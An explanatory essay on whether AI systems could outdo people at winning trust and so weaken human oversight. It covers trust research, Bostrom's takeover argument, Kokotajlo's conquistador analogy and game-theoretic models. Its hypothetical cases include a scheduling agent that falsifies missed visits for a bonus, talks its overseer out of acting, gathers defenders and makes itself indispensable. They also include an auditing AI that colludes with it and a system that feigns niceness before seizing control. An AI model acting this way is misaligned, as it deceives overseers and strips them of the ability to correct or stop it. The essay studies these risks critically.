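# Whether computers will surpass humans at building social trust, and what this means for human oversight

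## What trust-building is and what it would mean for a machine to be better at it

Trust-building is anything a party does that leads others to rely on it when it could let them down. People build trust by keeping promises, having friends vouch for them and signing contracts that a court will enforce. Software has begun to do some of this too. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language. Today's chatbots are built on LLMs, and many people take advice from them. An AI agent, usually also built on an LLM, takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor, and it may deal with people who have never met its owner. Some writers on AI safety argue that such systems could become better than people at winning and using trust, and that their human supervisors would then be unable to supervise them. Much of that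 argument depends on what "trust" and "better" mean, and both words are ambiguous.

### Hiring a stranger

Suppose Ana needs someone to look after her elderly father three afternoons a week. She doesn't know any carers. Her friend Carla tells her that Ben looked after Carla's mother for two years and never gave cause for complaint, so Ana hires him and gives him a key to the house.

When Ana gives Ben the key, she is trusting him. She makes herself vulnerable in the expectation that he will not exploit this. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), whose definition many later researchers adopted, added that this willingness to be vulnerable must hold whether or not one can monitor the other party. Ana cannot monitor Ben because she will be at work. Trustworthiness is how far Ben honours her trust once he is alone in the house. His reputation is what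 Carla and earlier families believe about his past conduct, which others use to decide how to treat him now. All these people form a trust network, a set of people or organisations in which trust passes along links. Ana's trust in Ben comes through Carla, so if Carla is honest but a poor judge of carers, or if Ben behaved well only because Carla worked from home, Ana will misjudge him too.

Mayer and colleagues sorted the grounds for trusting someone into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (holding to principles the other person accepts). In their model, integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only as they spend time together. Ability is specific to a domain, so Ana may trust Ben with her father's medicines but not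 with his tax return. They also distinguished trust from cooperation. An employee can work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any foul play. Cooperating with a machine therefore does not show that someone trusts it.

Many philosophers think trust requires more than a willingness to take a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* sets out Annette Baier's view that trust is the kind of reliance that another party can betray, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint its owner. On that view, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a chatbot rather than just rely on it. The dispute makes little difference to oversight, because someone who gives a system her passwords is exposed whether she trusts it or only relies on it.

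### The trust game

Economists measure trust with an experiment called the trust game. Two anonymous strangers start with 10 euros each. The sender may pass any part of her 10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The receiver then decides how much to give back. Say the sender passes 6, which becomes 18. If the receiver returns 9, the sender ends with 13 and the receiver with 19, so both are better off. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender has 4 and the receiver 28. Experimenters read the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

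A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who foresees this sends nothing, so both stay at 10 and together forgo up to 20 euros. Most people don't play this way. In the original experiment, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, 30 of 32 senders passed something, on average $5.16 of their $10, according to EconPort's summary *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) analysed games played by 7,236 people in representative samples from six rich countries. Senders passed 60% of their money on average, and receivers returned 34% of what they held, including their own 10. At that rate a receiver holding 28 gives back between 9 and 10, so the friendly version of the example is close to how people usually play.

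Senders do not reliably profit from trusting. They gain only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum, and *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) cites a survey by Colin Camerer that put the return to trust at around zero.

The game also measures trust imprecisely. Kovacs and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a dictator game, where the recipient can return nothing. Some of what looks like trust is therefore probably generosity. This complicates any comparison with machines, because few people feel generous towards a program that has no use for money, so they may send it less without trusting it less. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends on whether people play with a simulated counterpart.

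Berg and her co-authors let each pair play only once, under a double-blind procedure that excluded reputation, contracts and threats of punishment. When the game is repeated, people stop relying on their general level of trust in strangers and go by the evidence about their particular partner. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* examines this kind of learning across many studies. Outside the laboratory, contracts and threats of punishment are also present.

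### Schneier's four systems

The security technologist Bruce Schneier based his account of trust on what the double-blind procedure removes. In his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, and in an online discussion of it on *Inkwell*, he started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a group does best if everyone cooperates but each member can gain by cheating. Societies limit cheating with four systems: morals, reputation, laws and security technology. Ben's conscience makes him unwilling to steal from an old man, he needs a reference for his next job, the law would punish him for theft, and a lock on the medicine cabinet makes theft harder. Schneier remarked that all of this is really coercion, although nobody calls it that.

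Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, split the four into pairs. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, which is trust in a particular party based on acquaintance, character and reputation. Laws and security technology support social trust, which is reliance on strangers and systems because laws, institutions and security measures constrain them. Someone who asks a friend to carry a parcel across town relies on what she knows about the friend, but she can send it through the Post Office without knowing anything about the clerk. Only the postal arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery network, and in *Technological Advances*, a chapter of the 2012 book, Schneier gave scale as the reason societies had to shift from personal to impersonal trust.

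The two pairs overlap more than Schneier suggests. He credits Uber with making a dangerous trade safer through rules, surveillance and star ratings, and he counts this as social trust. But a star rating is also a reputation, which a company collects from people who will never meet. The overlap matters for AI because software could earn or forge ratings in bulk. A fake identity is an account or persona that hides who controls it, and one controller may run many. Mayer and colleagues would also hesitate to call social trust "trust", since Schneier reduces it to reliability and predictability. In their example, a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone willing to risk bringing it.

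Schneier warns that people will mistake AI services for friends. They already make this mistake with companies, which encourage it with mascots and chatty social media accounts. A chatbot makes the mistake much easier because it talks like a person, and people tend to assume that a thing is the same inside as it is on the surface. But the chatbot is a system that a company built and controls. When it recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel suited her best or paid the company a commission. Schneier calls such a service a double agent. Disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, would not obviously prevent the mistake. Most users already know that a chatbot is software, and Schneier argues that people slip into treating even cartoon characters as people.

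He offered this as a prediction, with examples but no measurements. It could come true without much skill from the machine, given a friendly interface and a customer who has few alternatives. In 2023 Schneier also held that AI systems have no agency and that some human is always responsible for what they do, though he allowed that this might change. The claim that machines will surpass people at building trust is stronger because it is about skill and because it extends to systems that their controllers can no longer control.

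### Four abilities, three yardsticks

"Better at building trust" runs together at least four abilities that an experimenter can test separately.

- **Winning a person's trust** means getting one person to take a risk on the system: to send it 6 out of 10, follow its medical advice or give it a password.
- **Sustaining cooperation** takes many rounds and includes patching things up after a mistake. It has a bad form, collusion, in which parties cooperate at the expense of those they are supposed to serve or compete with.
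- **Building a reputation among many people** means that people who have mostly never dealt with the system come to think well of its past conduct.
- **Turning trust into influence** is what Ben would do if, after a year, he asked Ana to recommend him to the whole street and then to add his name to her father's bank account.

These can come apart. Plenty of likeable people never get anybody to do anything.

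Whether a machine is better than humans at building trust depends as much on whom it is compared with as on which ability is measured. Most people are not very good at winning over strangers, so a machine might beat the average person and still lose to a professional fundraiser or a practised con artist. It could also be compared with an organisation such as a bank, which has thousands of staff, decades of records and a legal standing that no single expert has. The table gives an invented example of a result that would count as better in each case.

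| Ability | Better than an average person | Better than an expert | Better than an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a person's trust | Strangers send it more in a trust game than they send each other | Patients confide in it more than in an experienced therapist | Savers would sooner give it their money than an established bank |
| Sustaining cooperation | Its partnerships last more rounds than those of ordinary players | It keeps a quarrelling joint venture together longer than a skilled mediator does | It holds competitors to an agreement better than a trade association with written rules |
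| Building a reputation among many people | Its shop earns better ratings than a typical seller's for the same goods | It makes an unknown client better liked than a good publicist can | People who have never used it rate it above a well-known charity |
| Turning trust into influence | More people act on its recommendation than on an acquaintance's | It raises more money per donor than a professional fundraiser | It moves more votes than a political party with its full staff and budget |

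A pass in one cell would be weak evidence of a pass in the next. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a halo effect in which people take strong performance on a specific task for broad competence. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a persuasion experiment and take it as proof about reputations. It also matters whether the score is per conversation or in total. A system that is average in each conversation but holds a million at once might raise more money than any human fundraiser without being a better fundraiser in the sense most people have in mind.

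### Deserved and undeserved trust

Everything in the table concerns how much trust a system gets, but a system can be trusted a great deal without deserving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, an attitude that one party holds, from trustworthiness, a property of the other party. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls unwarranted confidence in a system overtrust and the rejection of a safe and reliable system undertrust. Both occur among people too. A family might give its house key to a swindler with forged references and refuse it to an honest carer who has just moved to town. Undertrust can also do harm, since in medicine it can leave patients without an accurate diagnosis that they could have had.

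Asking people how much they trust a system therefore cannot show whether they should trust it. Users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, so researchers need to measure its performance separately. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. A tired clerk, for example, may accept every suggestion without trusting any of them.

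### What oversight asks of people

Human oversight is the ability of people to see what an AI system does, judge it accurately, and correct, restrict or stop the system. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that oversight has to be deliberate, with particular people assigned to monitor and to intervene, and that it usually takes several layers. For example, in a hospital that uses AI in radiology, a radiologist corrects a wrong report on one patient. Developers watch for a decline in accuracy over many scans and retrain the system if they find one. A compliance officer enforces the rules and contracts that apply to both.

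*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a human overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, such as a stop button that works. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what would avert it. She needs self-control, which she can lose if the job is so dull that her mind wanders. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to avert the risk.

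Trust affects some of these more than others. An overseer who trusts a system may rely on its output instead of looking for herself, which psychologists call automation bias. Her knowledge is then only as good as the system's account. If she has grown fond of the system, or feels that it has earned her loyalty, she may no longer want to stop it. Her causal power is less vulnerable, because trusting a system doesn't disconnect its stop button. But overseers get their authority from managers and legislators, and a system might win their trust as well.

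Oversight can weaken without bad faith or even carelessness, because trust partly substitutes for checking. Mayer and colleagues expected trust to replace supervision in self-directed work teams, where managers cannot watch everyone. An office that has found its AI system reliable for a year has sensible reasons to check it less. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* describes overreliance as typically unintentional. It lists smooth interfaces and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative among the things that signal to people that oversight is unnecessary.

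Layers of oversight help somewhat. A compliance officer who reads monthly error rates never chats with the system, so its manner can't directly influence her, although she has to trust whoever compiles the figures. Blanket suspicion helps less. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, override outputs that were accurate and fair. Ana could hire a second person to watch Ben all afternoon, but she would then be paying two people and would still have to decide whether to trust the second one.

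## The argument that machines will overtake people and escape their oversight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Chapter 6 describes six abilities that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as strategy, hacking, technology research, making money, improving its own intelligence, and "social manipulation". Social manipulation would help a system escape human control, gather supporters and steer what people do. For instance, a system kept on an isolated computer might persuade its engineers to connect it to the internet.

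Bostrom counted an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so outdoing a professional fundraiser, or even a bank, would not be enough. But a system would not need all six superpowers at the start, because one that was good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. In his scenario, the system then works in secret on a long-term plan while pretending to be nice. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly and people's trust is no longer useful to it.

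The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent system facing a human to a human facing a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. Social skill in particular may have a limit, since probably nobody, however clever, could persuade Ana to sign over her father's house to a stranger this afternoon.

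### The premises

The argument about trust can do without superpowers. A system only has to be better than the people and organisations that supervise it. Its premises are:

1. AI systems will become better than their overseers, and better than the organisations those overseers work for, at winning trust, sustaining cooperation, building reputations and turning trust into influence.
2. People will rely on these systems even when they know that they are dealing with machines.
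3. This reliance will weaken oversight, because overseers will check less or will be unable to act on what they find.
4. Some of these systems will do things that their overseers ought to stop.
5. Laws, audits and rival AI systems will not make up for the weakened oversight in time.

If all five are true, people will lose control of some systems that they had good reason to stop.

The fourth premise is unrelated to social skill, and Bostrom supported it separately. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book, puts the claim about superpowers next to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals. A charming system could therefore have almost any goal. The premise could also be true because the system does what a dishonest owner wants. In that case the owner keeps control, but regulators and customers lose it.

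### Why machines might be better at it

Suppose a county council uses an AI agent to arrange home carers for 3,000 families. The agent phones the families, assigns carers and handles complaints. Ruth, a council officer, supervises it.

The agent can keep a record of every call, so it can look up that Ana's father hates morning baths and that it promised her in March to send the same carer each week. This lets it offer, in every call, some of the evidence of benevolence that Mayer and colleagues expected to build up slowly. It can also keep its promises better than an overworked human scheduler, which would make it more trustworthy as well as more trusted. But the same records, which Ruth can also read if she has time, show which excuse each family accepted last time.

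A human scheduler might know 60 families well. The agent can talk to all 3,000 on the same evening, so before long most people in the county know someone who has had a good experience with it. It can also try one apology on half of its callers and another on the rest, and keep whichever works better. But all these conversations share one reputation. If the agent badly mistreats one family and a newspaper prints the story, the other 2,999 will wonder about their own carers.

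A swindler will spend months only on a victim rich enough to justify the effort. If a machine can do the talking, it becomes worthwhile to befriend a pensioner with £400 or a junior clerk with a useful password. But people value a friend's visit partly because she could have spent the afternoon elsewhere. Once they realise that a machine's attention takes almost no time or money to provide, they may stop taking it as a sign of goodwill.

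An AI agent does not get irritable on the ninth call from the same confused client. Its patience also lets it wait a long time between earning trust and exploiting it. In a repeated trust game, a receiver could return half of everything for fifty rounds and then keep it all once the stakes are high. A human con artist has to cover living expenses while waiting. It is less clear that an AI system could keep to such a plan for years, because developers often replace their models and the replacement might not continue the plan.

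Developers also commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a model to produce more of the kind people prefer. A salesman learns from perhaps a few thousand customers in his career, while a model can learn from far more ratings. Raters reward accuracy when they can recognise it, but they may also reward confidence, warmth and agreement. So a model could become more trusted without becoming more trustworthy, even if nobody intends it. Developers could use the same method to reward a model for admitting mistakes.

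Finally, copies can share what they learn. If one copy of the agent finds a good way to calm angry relatives, the developer can train the others to do the same, or the copies can read about it in a shared file. People need long apprenticeships to pass on such skills. Copies can also share a reputation with some justification, since a family's good experience with the agent in one county is evidence about the same agent in the next, whereas Ben's good record is no evidence about his cousin. Faults spread in the same way, so a copy that has learned to hide missed visits could pass that on too.

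Memory, parallel conversations, low cost and patience mostly multiply whatever social skill a system already has. They give the system a large advantage over a single person but a much smaller one over an organisation such as a bank, which also keeps files, talks to many people at once and keeps operating when staff leave. Training on feedback and shared learning are more likely to improve the skill itself.

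### Four routes from trust to weaker oversight

Now suppose the council pays a bonus for completed visits, and the agent starts recording some missed visits as completed. Ruth should stop it, but trust could make that harder in four ways.

**The agent persuades the overseer.** A client complains that nobody came on Tuesday. The agent tells Ruth that the client has dementia and forgets visits. That explanation was true the last forty times, so Ruth closes the complaint. She can still stop the agent, but she no longer has the information that would lead her to do so.

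**Other people defend the agent.** Perhaps Ruth is not convinced and proposes to suspend the agent for a month. Families who enjoy their calls with it write to their councillors, and the manager who bought it objects too, because his own reputation is at stake. The council overrules her. These allies may be sincere and right about their own cases, and the agent need not have asked them for anything.

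**The council cannot do without the agent.** Two years ago the council dismissed its human schedulers, and only the agent now has a record of which carer holds which key. If Ruth switches it off, some clients will miss meals and medicines. The council might therefore keep it running even if everyone knew about the false records. Trust mattered earlier, when the council decided that it no longer needed the schedulers. This route requires the least social skill of the four. Many organisations cannot get rid of an old database, which has no social skill at all, so people's dependence on a system does not prove that it has surpassed them socially.

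**Another AI system vouches for it.** Ruth can't check on 3,000 families, so the council buys a second AI system to audit the first, and the auditor reports that all is well. The auditor may have the same blind spot as the first system, because the same developer trained both. Or the two may be colluding. Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AI systems will coordinate much more easily than people can, and if so, collusion would be easier too. Ruth would see the same clean report either way. She is in the position Ana was in with Carla's recommendation, except that Ruth knows less about the auditor than Ana knew about Carla.

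Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. If the council had to keep four human schedulers in regular practice, it could safely switch the agent off, but Ruth would be just as easy to persuade.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) wrote that there is a historical precedent for a weak party gaining power through allies. He was arguing against a simple picture of takeover in which an AI system starts in a laboratory with almost no resources, and so needs some godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

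Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He fought some local groups and allied with others, entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of the capital then revolted and drove him out with heavy losses. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city-state hostile to the Aztecs, and by the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and took over the whole region.

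Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at a meeting after promising peace, then ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes from enemies with more cannons. He also relied on local allies.

Kokotajlo attributed these successes to moderately better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had learned from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which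 you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next one. For AI, he imagined a faction of people with AI advisers defeating a faction without them, after which the advisers somehow end up in charge.

Kokotajlo said that he was no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He at first added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Readers, among them Matthew Barnett, objected that he had neglected disease. Plague did not help Afonso. As for Cortés, Kokotajlo replied to one reader that smallpox broke out in the capital only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled, and that it struck his allies as well as his enemies.

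This reply works better for some of the cases than for others. Pizarro walked into an empire that already had both an epidemic and a civil war. Afonso took ports, which is a smaller feat than conquering an empire. Even in Mexico, disease affected the politics. Macmillan's history textbook *The Fall of the Aztecs* calls the outcome a political defeat, not one decided by technology, but one of the political causes it lists is the death of the emperor's successor from smallpox within months. The dispute depends partly on what an epidemic does to a state. If the epidemic had only killed nine people in ten, Cortés would still have been hopelessly outnumbered. But if it also killed the commanders and left nobody to bring in the harvest, it may have removed nearly all of the state's power.

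The effect of Spanish weapons and armour is harder to assess. Kokotajlo accepts that the Spanish won partly because of their technology, but he points out that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

The strongest objection to using the analogy as an argument about social skill is that the region was already divided. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, as the Aztecs were, and many were subjects of the empire. They did not follow Cortés out of devotion. When the defenders killed or captured about 80 Spaniards in late June 1521, tens of thousands of allies went home, and they came back in July, when the defenders were retreating. The archaeologist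 David Carballo adds in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and fought the Spanish before joining them. Its leaders expected a new overlord to collect taxes and otherwise leave them alone, as overlords in the region generally did, but Spain intended a different kind of empire.

The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for war and misjudged their partner. This could have happened even if Cortés was no better a diplomat than the Aztecs, and the stories of his brilliance come largely from veterans who, as Restall says, were promoting themselves. The analogy is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer with superior social skill can take over. It is better evidence that a newcomer can find allies wherever people are already fighting each other. That ought to worry people too, because companies and governments have plenty of rivals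 and would like a powerful assistant to help against them.

The Aztecs also had no way to inspect Cortés before he arrived, retrain him or switch him off. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a post written with help from the LLM GPT-4, suggests that an AI system with rivals might act too soon and that people might then defeat it. Cortés struck early because he feared that another European would get there first, and he nearly lost.

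### Objections

People may trust a machine less because it is a machine, as Johnson and Mislin's trust-game results suggest. Suppose they send a human stranger 6 out of 10 and send a machine with the same record 4. To be trusted more than the stranger, the machine has to be better by more than that gap. The gap might protect people from a system they have just met, but it could shrink as the machine builds up a record with them. A system that uses a fake human identity avoids it. The gap also doesn't help a council that has dismissed its schedulers.

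Some people think that trust needs vulnerability on both sides. Ana can trust Ben partly because he has something to lose, whereas a machine needs no income and doesn't care about its reputation. *Trust and Cooperation*, a 2022 essay by an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, describes how cooperation exposes each partner to exploitation by the others, but its definition of trust mentions only the vulnerability of the person who trusts. Savers trust banks without supposing that a bank can suffer. A customer may also reasonably trust a machine because its developer has money and a reputation to lose. This works only while the developer controls the machine, which the argument puts in doubt.

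The essay suggests a different limit on exploitation. A decision-maker whose goals leave out trust and the welfare of society will exploit its partners whenever it benefits from doing so, and people will then become less willing to cooperate with anyone. A careless exploiter would use up the trust it depends on, which would also harm everyone else, but it could preserve that trust if it were patient and cheated rarely.

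Another hope is that AI systems will watch each other. A rival developer's system would have a strong incentive to report the false visit records, and a court could act on the report. Robin Hanson similarly hopes that AI systems will keep the peace among themselves under laws that also protect people. Rivalry can bring out facts, but if two systems accuse each other of lying, Ruth has to decide which to believe, and the more persuasive one has an advantage. Rivalry also doesn't reliably protect the people caught in the middle. Kokotajlo notes that the conquistadors still won even though they fought one another throughout their conquests.

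The last objection is that widespread trust in a trustworthy machine would be a good thing. This is true, and if the agent really did get a carer to every client on time, Ruth would waste public money by double-checking each visit. Someone who makes this objection is denying the fourth premise, that some of these systems will do things their overseers ought to stop. But an agent that deserves trust may look the same to Ruth as one that has only won it, and if she stops checking, she will not notice when an update makes a trustworthy agent untrustworthy. The sensible response is to keep some checks that don't depend on how much anyone likes the system, such as phoning thirty randomly chosen families a month.

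### What would test the premises

Most of the argument is empirical. However, whether relying on a machine counts as "trust" is a matter of definition, and what an overseer should stop is partly a value judgement.

| Premise | What would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become better at building trust than their overseers and the organisations behind them | Comparisons with average people, experts and organisations on the same task, repeated as models improve | Scores that level off below those of experts or organisations |
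| People rely on known machines | Trust games and advice experiments in which people know their partner is a machine, over weeks as well as minutes | A discount that persists however well the machine behaves |
| Reliance weakens oversight | Planting known errors in a system's work and counting how many its overseers catch as their trust grows; trial shutdowns | Overseers who catch as many errors after a year, and organisations that cope without the system |
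| Some systems do things that overseers ought to stop | Audits, incident records, and tests in which a system could gain by deceiving people | Systems that stay honest when deception would pay and nobody seems to be watching |
| Other safeguards do not make up for it | Planting the same errors where auditors, courts or rival AI systems should find them | Outside checks that catch what the overseer missed in time to prevent harm |

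The rows need different kinds of evidence. A conversation experiment can show that an LLM persuades strangers better than a professional does, but not whether a hospital could switch the LLM off. Experiments are also short. An hour-long test couldn't distinguish an honest system from one that behaves well for two years before it cheats.

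## Formal models of cooperation and reputation

Game theory can show when a partner would gain by cheating, though it cannot predict what a particular partner will do. Suppose two neighbouring counties each use an AI agent to schedule home carers, and the agents have agreed to lend each other carers. Every week, each agent can either lend or refuse by claiming that it has nobody to spare. If both lend, each scores 3. If both refuse, each scores 1. If only one refuses, it scores 5 and the lender scores 0.

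In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The payoffs are T = 5 (the temptation to cheat a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward when both cooperate), P = 1 (the punishment when both cheat) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a cheat). Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) call these the traditional values in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. If the agents deal with each other only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both cheat and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by cooperating.

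### Repeated dealings

Suppose the agents now deal with each other every week, and each follows a simple rule: lend until the other refuses, then refuse forever. Whether this rule keeps them lending depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one point next week. It reflects both the agents' patience and the chance that they will deal with each other again next week.

An agent that always lends scores 3 a week, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) today. An agent that cheats scores 5 this week and 1 a week afterwards, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Lending is at least as good if

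3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

That assumes the victim always notices a false refusal. Suppose instead that the victim notices only half the time. Cheating once still gains 2 points this week (5 instead of 3). If the victim notices, the cheater loses 2 points a week from next week on, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 2 only when δ is at least 2/3. If the victim notices one cheat in ten, the threshold is about 0.91.

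An AI agent's patience gives it a high discount factor only if its developer keeps it running. If it has a 10% chance each week of being replaced by a model that ignores its agreements, its weekly discount factor cannot exceed 0.9. A county council may well have a higher one, since it outlasts most software. Machines may have a clearer advantage in detecting false refusals. Two agents could catch most of them by sharing their complete records, which human schedulers cannot do with their memories, although software can also falsify records.

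Reputation changes an agent's incentives when it deals with thousands of people under one name. If it cheats one of 3,000 families and all of them hear of it, it gains 2 points once but loses 2 points a week in every one of those relationships, so even a very impatient agent would stay honest. But if it cheats all 3,000 in the same week, the gain also grows 3,000 times, and the discount factor needed to keep it honest returns to 0.5. A shared reputation therefore deters small-scale cheating much better than it deters cheating everyone at once.

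Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, because an agent that expects its partner to always refuse does best to refuse too. Cooperation between two parties may also be bad for everyone else. For example, an AI agent and the AI system that audits it could use the same rule to keep covering for each other.

### Cheap identities

Permanent punishment only works if the victim recognises the cheat next time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and expelled her, she joined other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last reported to be claiming that she was dying of AIDS.

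Suppose that cheating gains 2 points and that a cheat can return next week under a new name. The only penalty is then being treated as a newcomer, which loses the cheat c points. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 0.9c today, so it deters cheating only if 0.9c ≥ 2, or c is at least about 2.22. Honest newcomers face the same penalty, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

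A community can impose this loss on newcomers with less waste by exploiting them than by shunning them. If an established agent and a newcomer both refuse to lend for a week, the newcomer loses 2, slightly less than required, and the pair scores only 2 in total instead of 6. If only the established agent refuses, the newcomer loses 3 and the pair still scores 5, so established members need to exploit newcomers only about three times in four. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". On eBay, for instance, a seller may wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once.

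Friedman and Resnick asked whether any arrangement could do better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, everyone can look up the record of every name, and a fixed share of players is replaced each round. When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. When players can freely take new names, this fails. Full cooperation is still possible if everyone stops cooperating with everyone as soon as anybody cheats, but then one malicious player, or one who presses the wrong key, ends cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick proved that if such accidents happen occasionally, no arrangement does noticeably better than this treatment of newcomers.

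The loss is modest if few people come and go. By their formula, a community that replaces 10% of its members each round gets about 95% of the benefit of full cooperation, and one that replaces 20% gets about 89%. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* similarly finds that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, fails against cheats who keep changing their names, unless new identities cost enough.

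Entry fees could replace the dues, but they work poorly when some players are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which cheating gains 1 point, a lifetime of cooperation is worth at most 10, and rich players mind a fee only a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee must then exceed 100 to deter rich players from cheating, and no poor player would pay that to join.

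Software makes all of this harder. Its owner can open a thousand accounts and let them age, so a waiting period is hardly an obstacle. If the accounts can choose their partners, they can also pay their dues to each other, and the owner loses nothing overall. Random pairing rules this out in the model. A company that runs a large fleet of agents resembles the rich player, so a fee large enough to matter to it might keep out a small charity with one honest agent.

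Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that issues each person only one pseudonym per community, without learning which pseudonym is whose. For software, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, because there is no obvious limit on how many copies count as one program. Until something like that exists, disposable identities make it easier for machines to exploit trust and harder for an honest but unknown machine to win it. Established organisations fare best because they have too much to lose by abandoning their names.

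### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, software can show a partner the exact instructions it will follow. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player submits a program to play on her behalf and the programs can read each other. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate.

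1. Each program compares the other's text with its own.
2. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player scores 3.
3. If one player had handed in a different program, such as one that always defects, the texts would not have matched and the other program would have defected.
4. The player who switched would then have scored at most 1, so switching does not pay.

This works even with a discount factor of zero, so neither player needs a reputation or a second meeting. But it shows only that cooperation is possible, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if the others did their worst, including some very lopsided outcomes.

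The rule is also fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, the texts differ and both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Its program FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's logic is sound, no program can exploit it.

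A FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so when two FairBots meet, their decisions seem circular. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this. If a formal system can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If X had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

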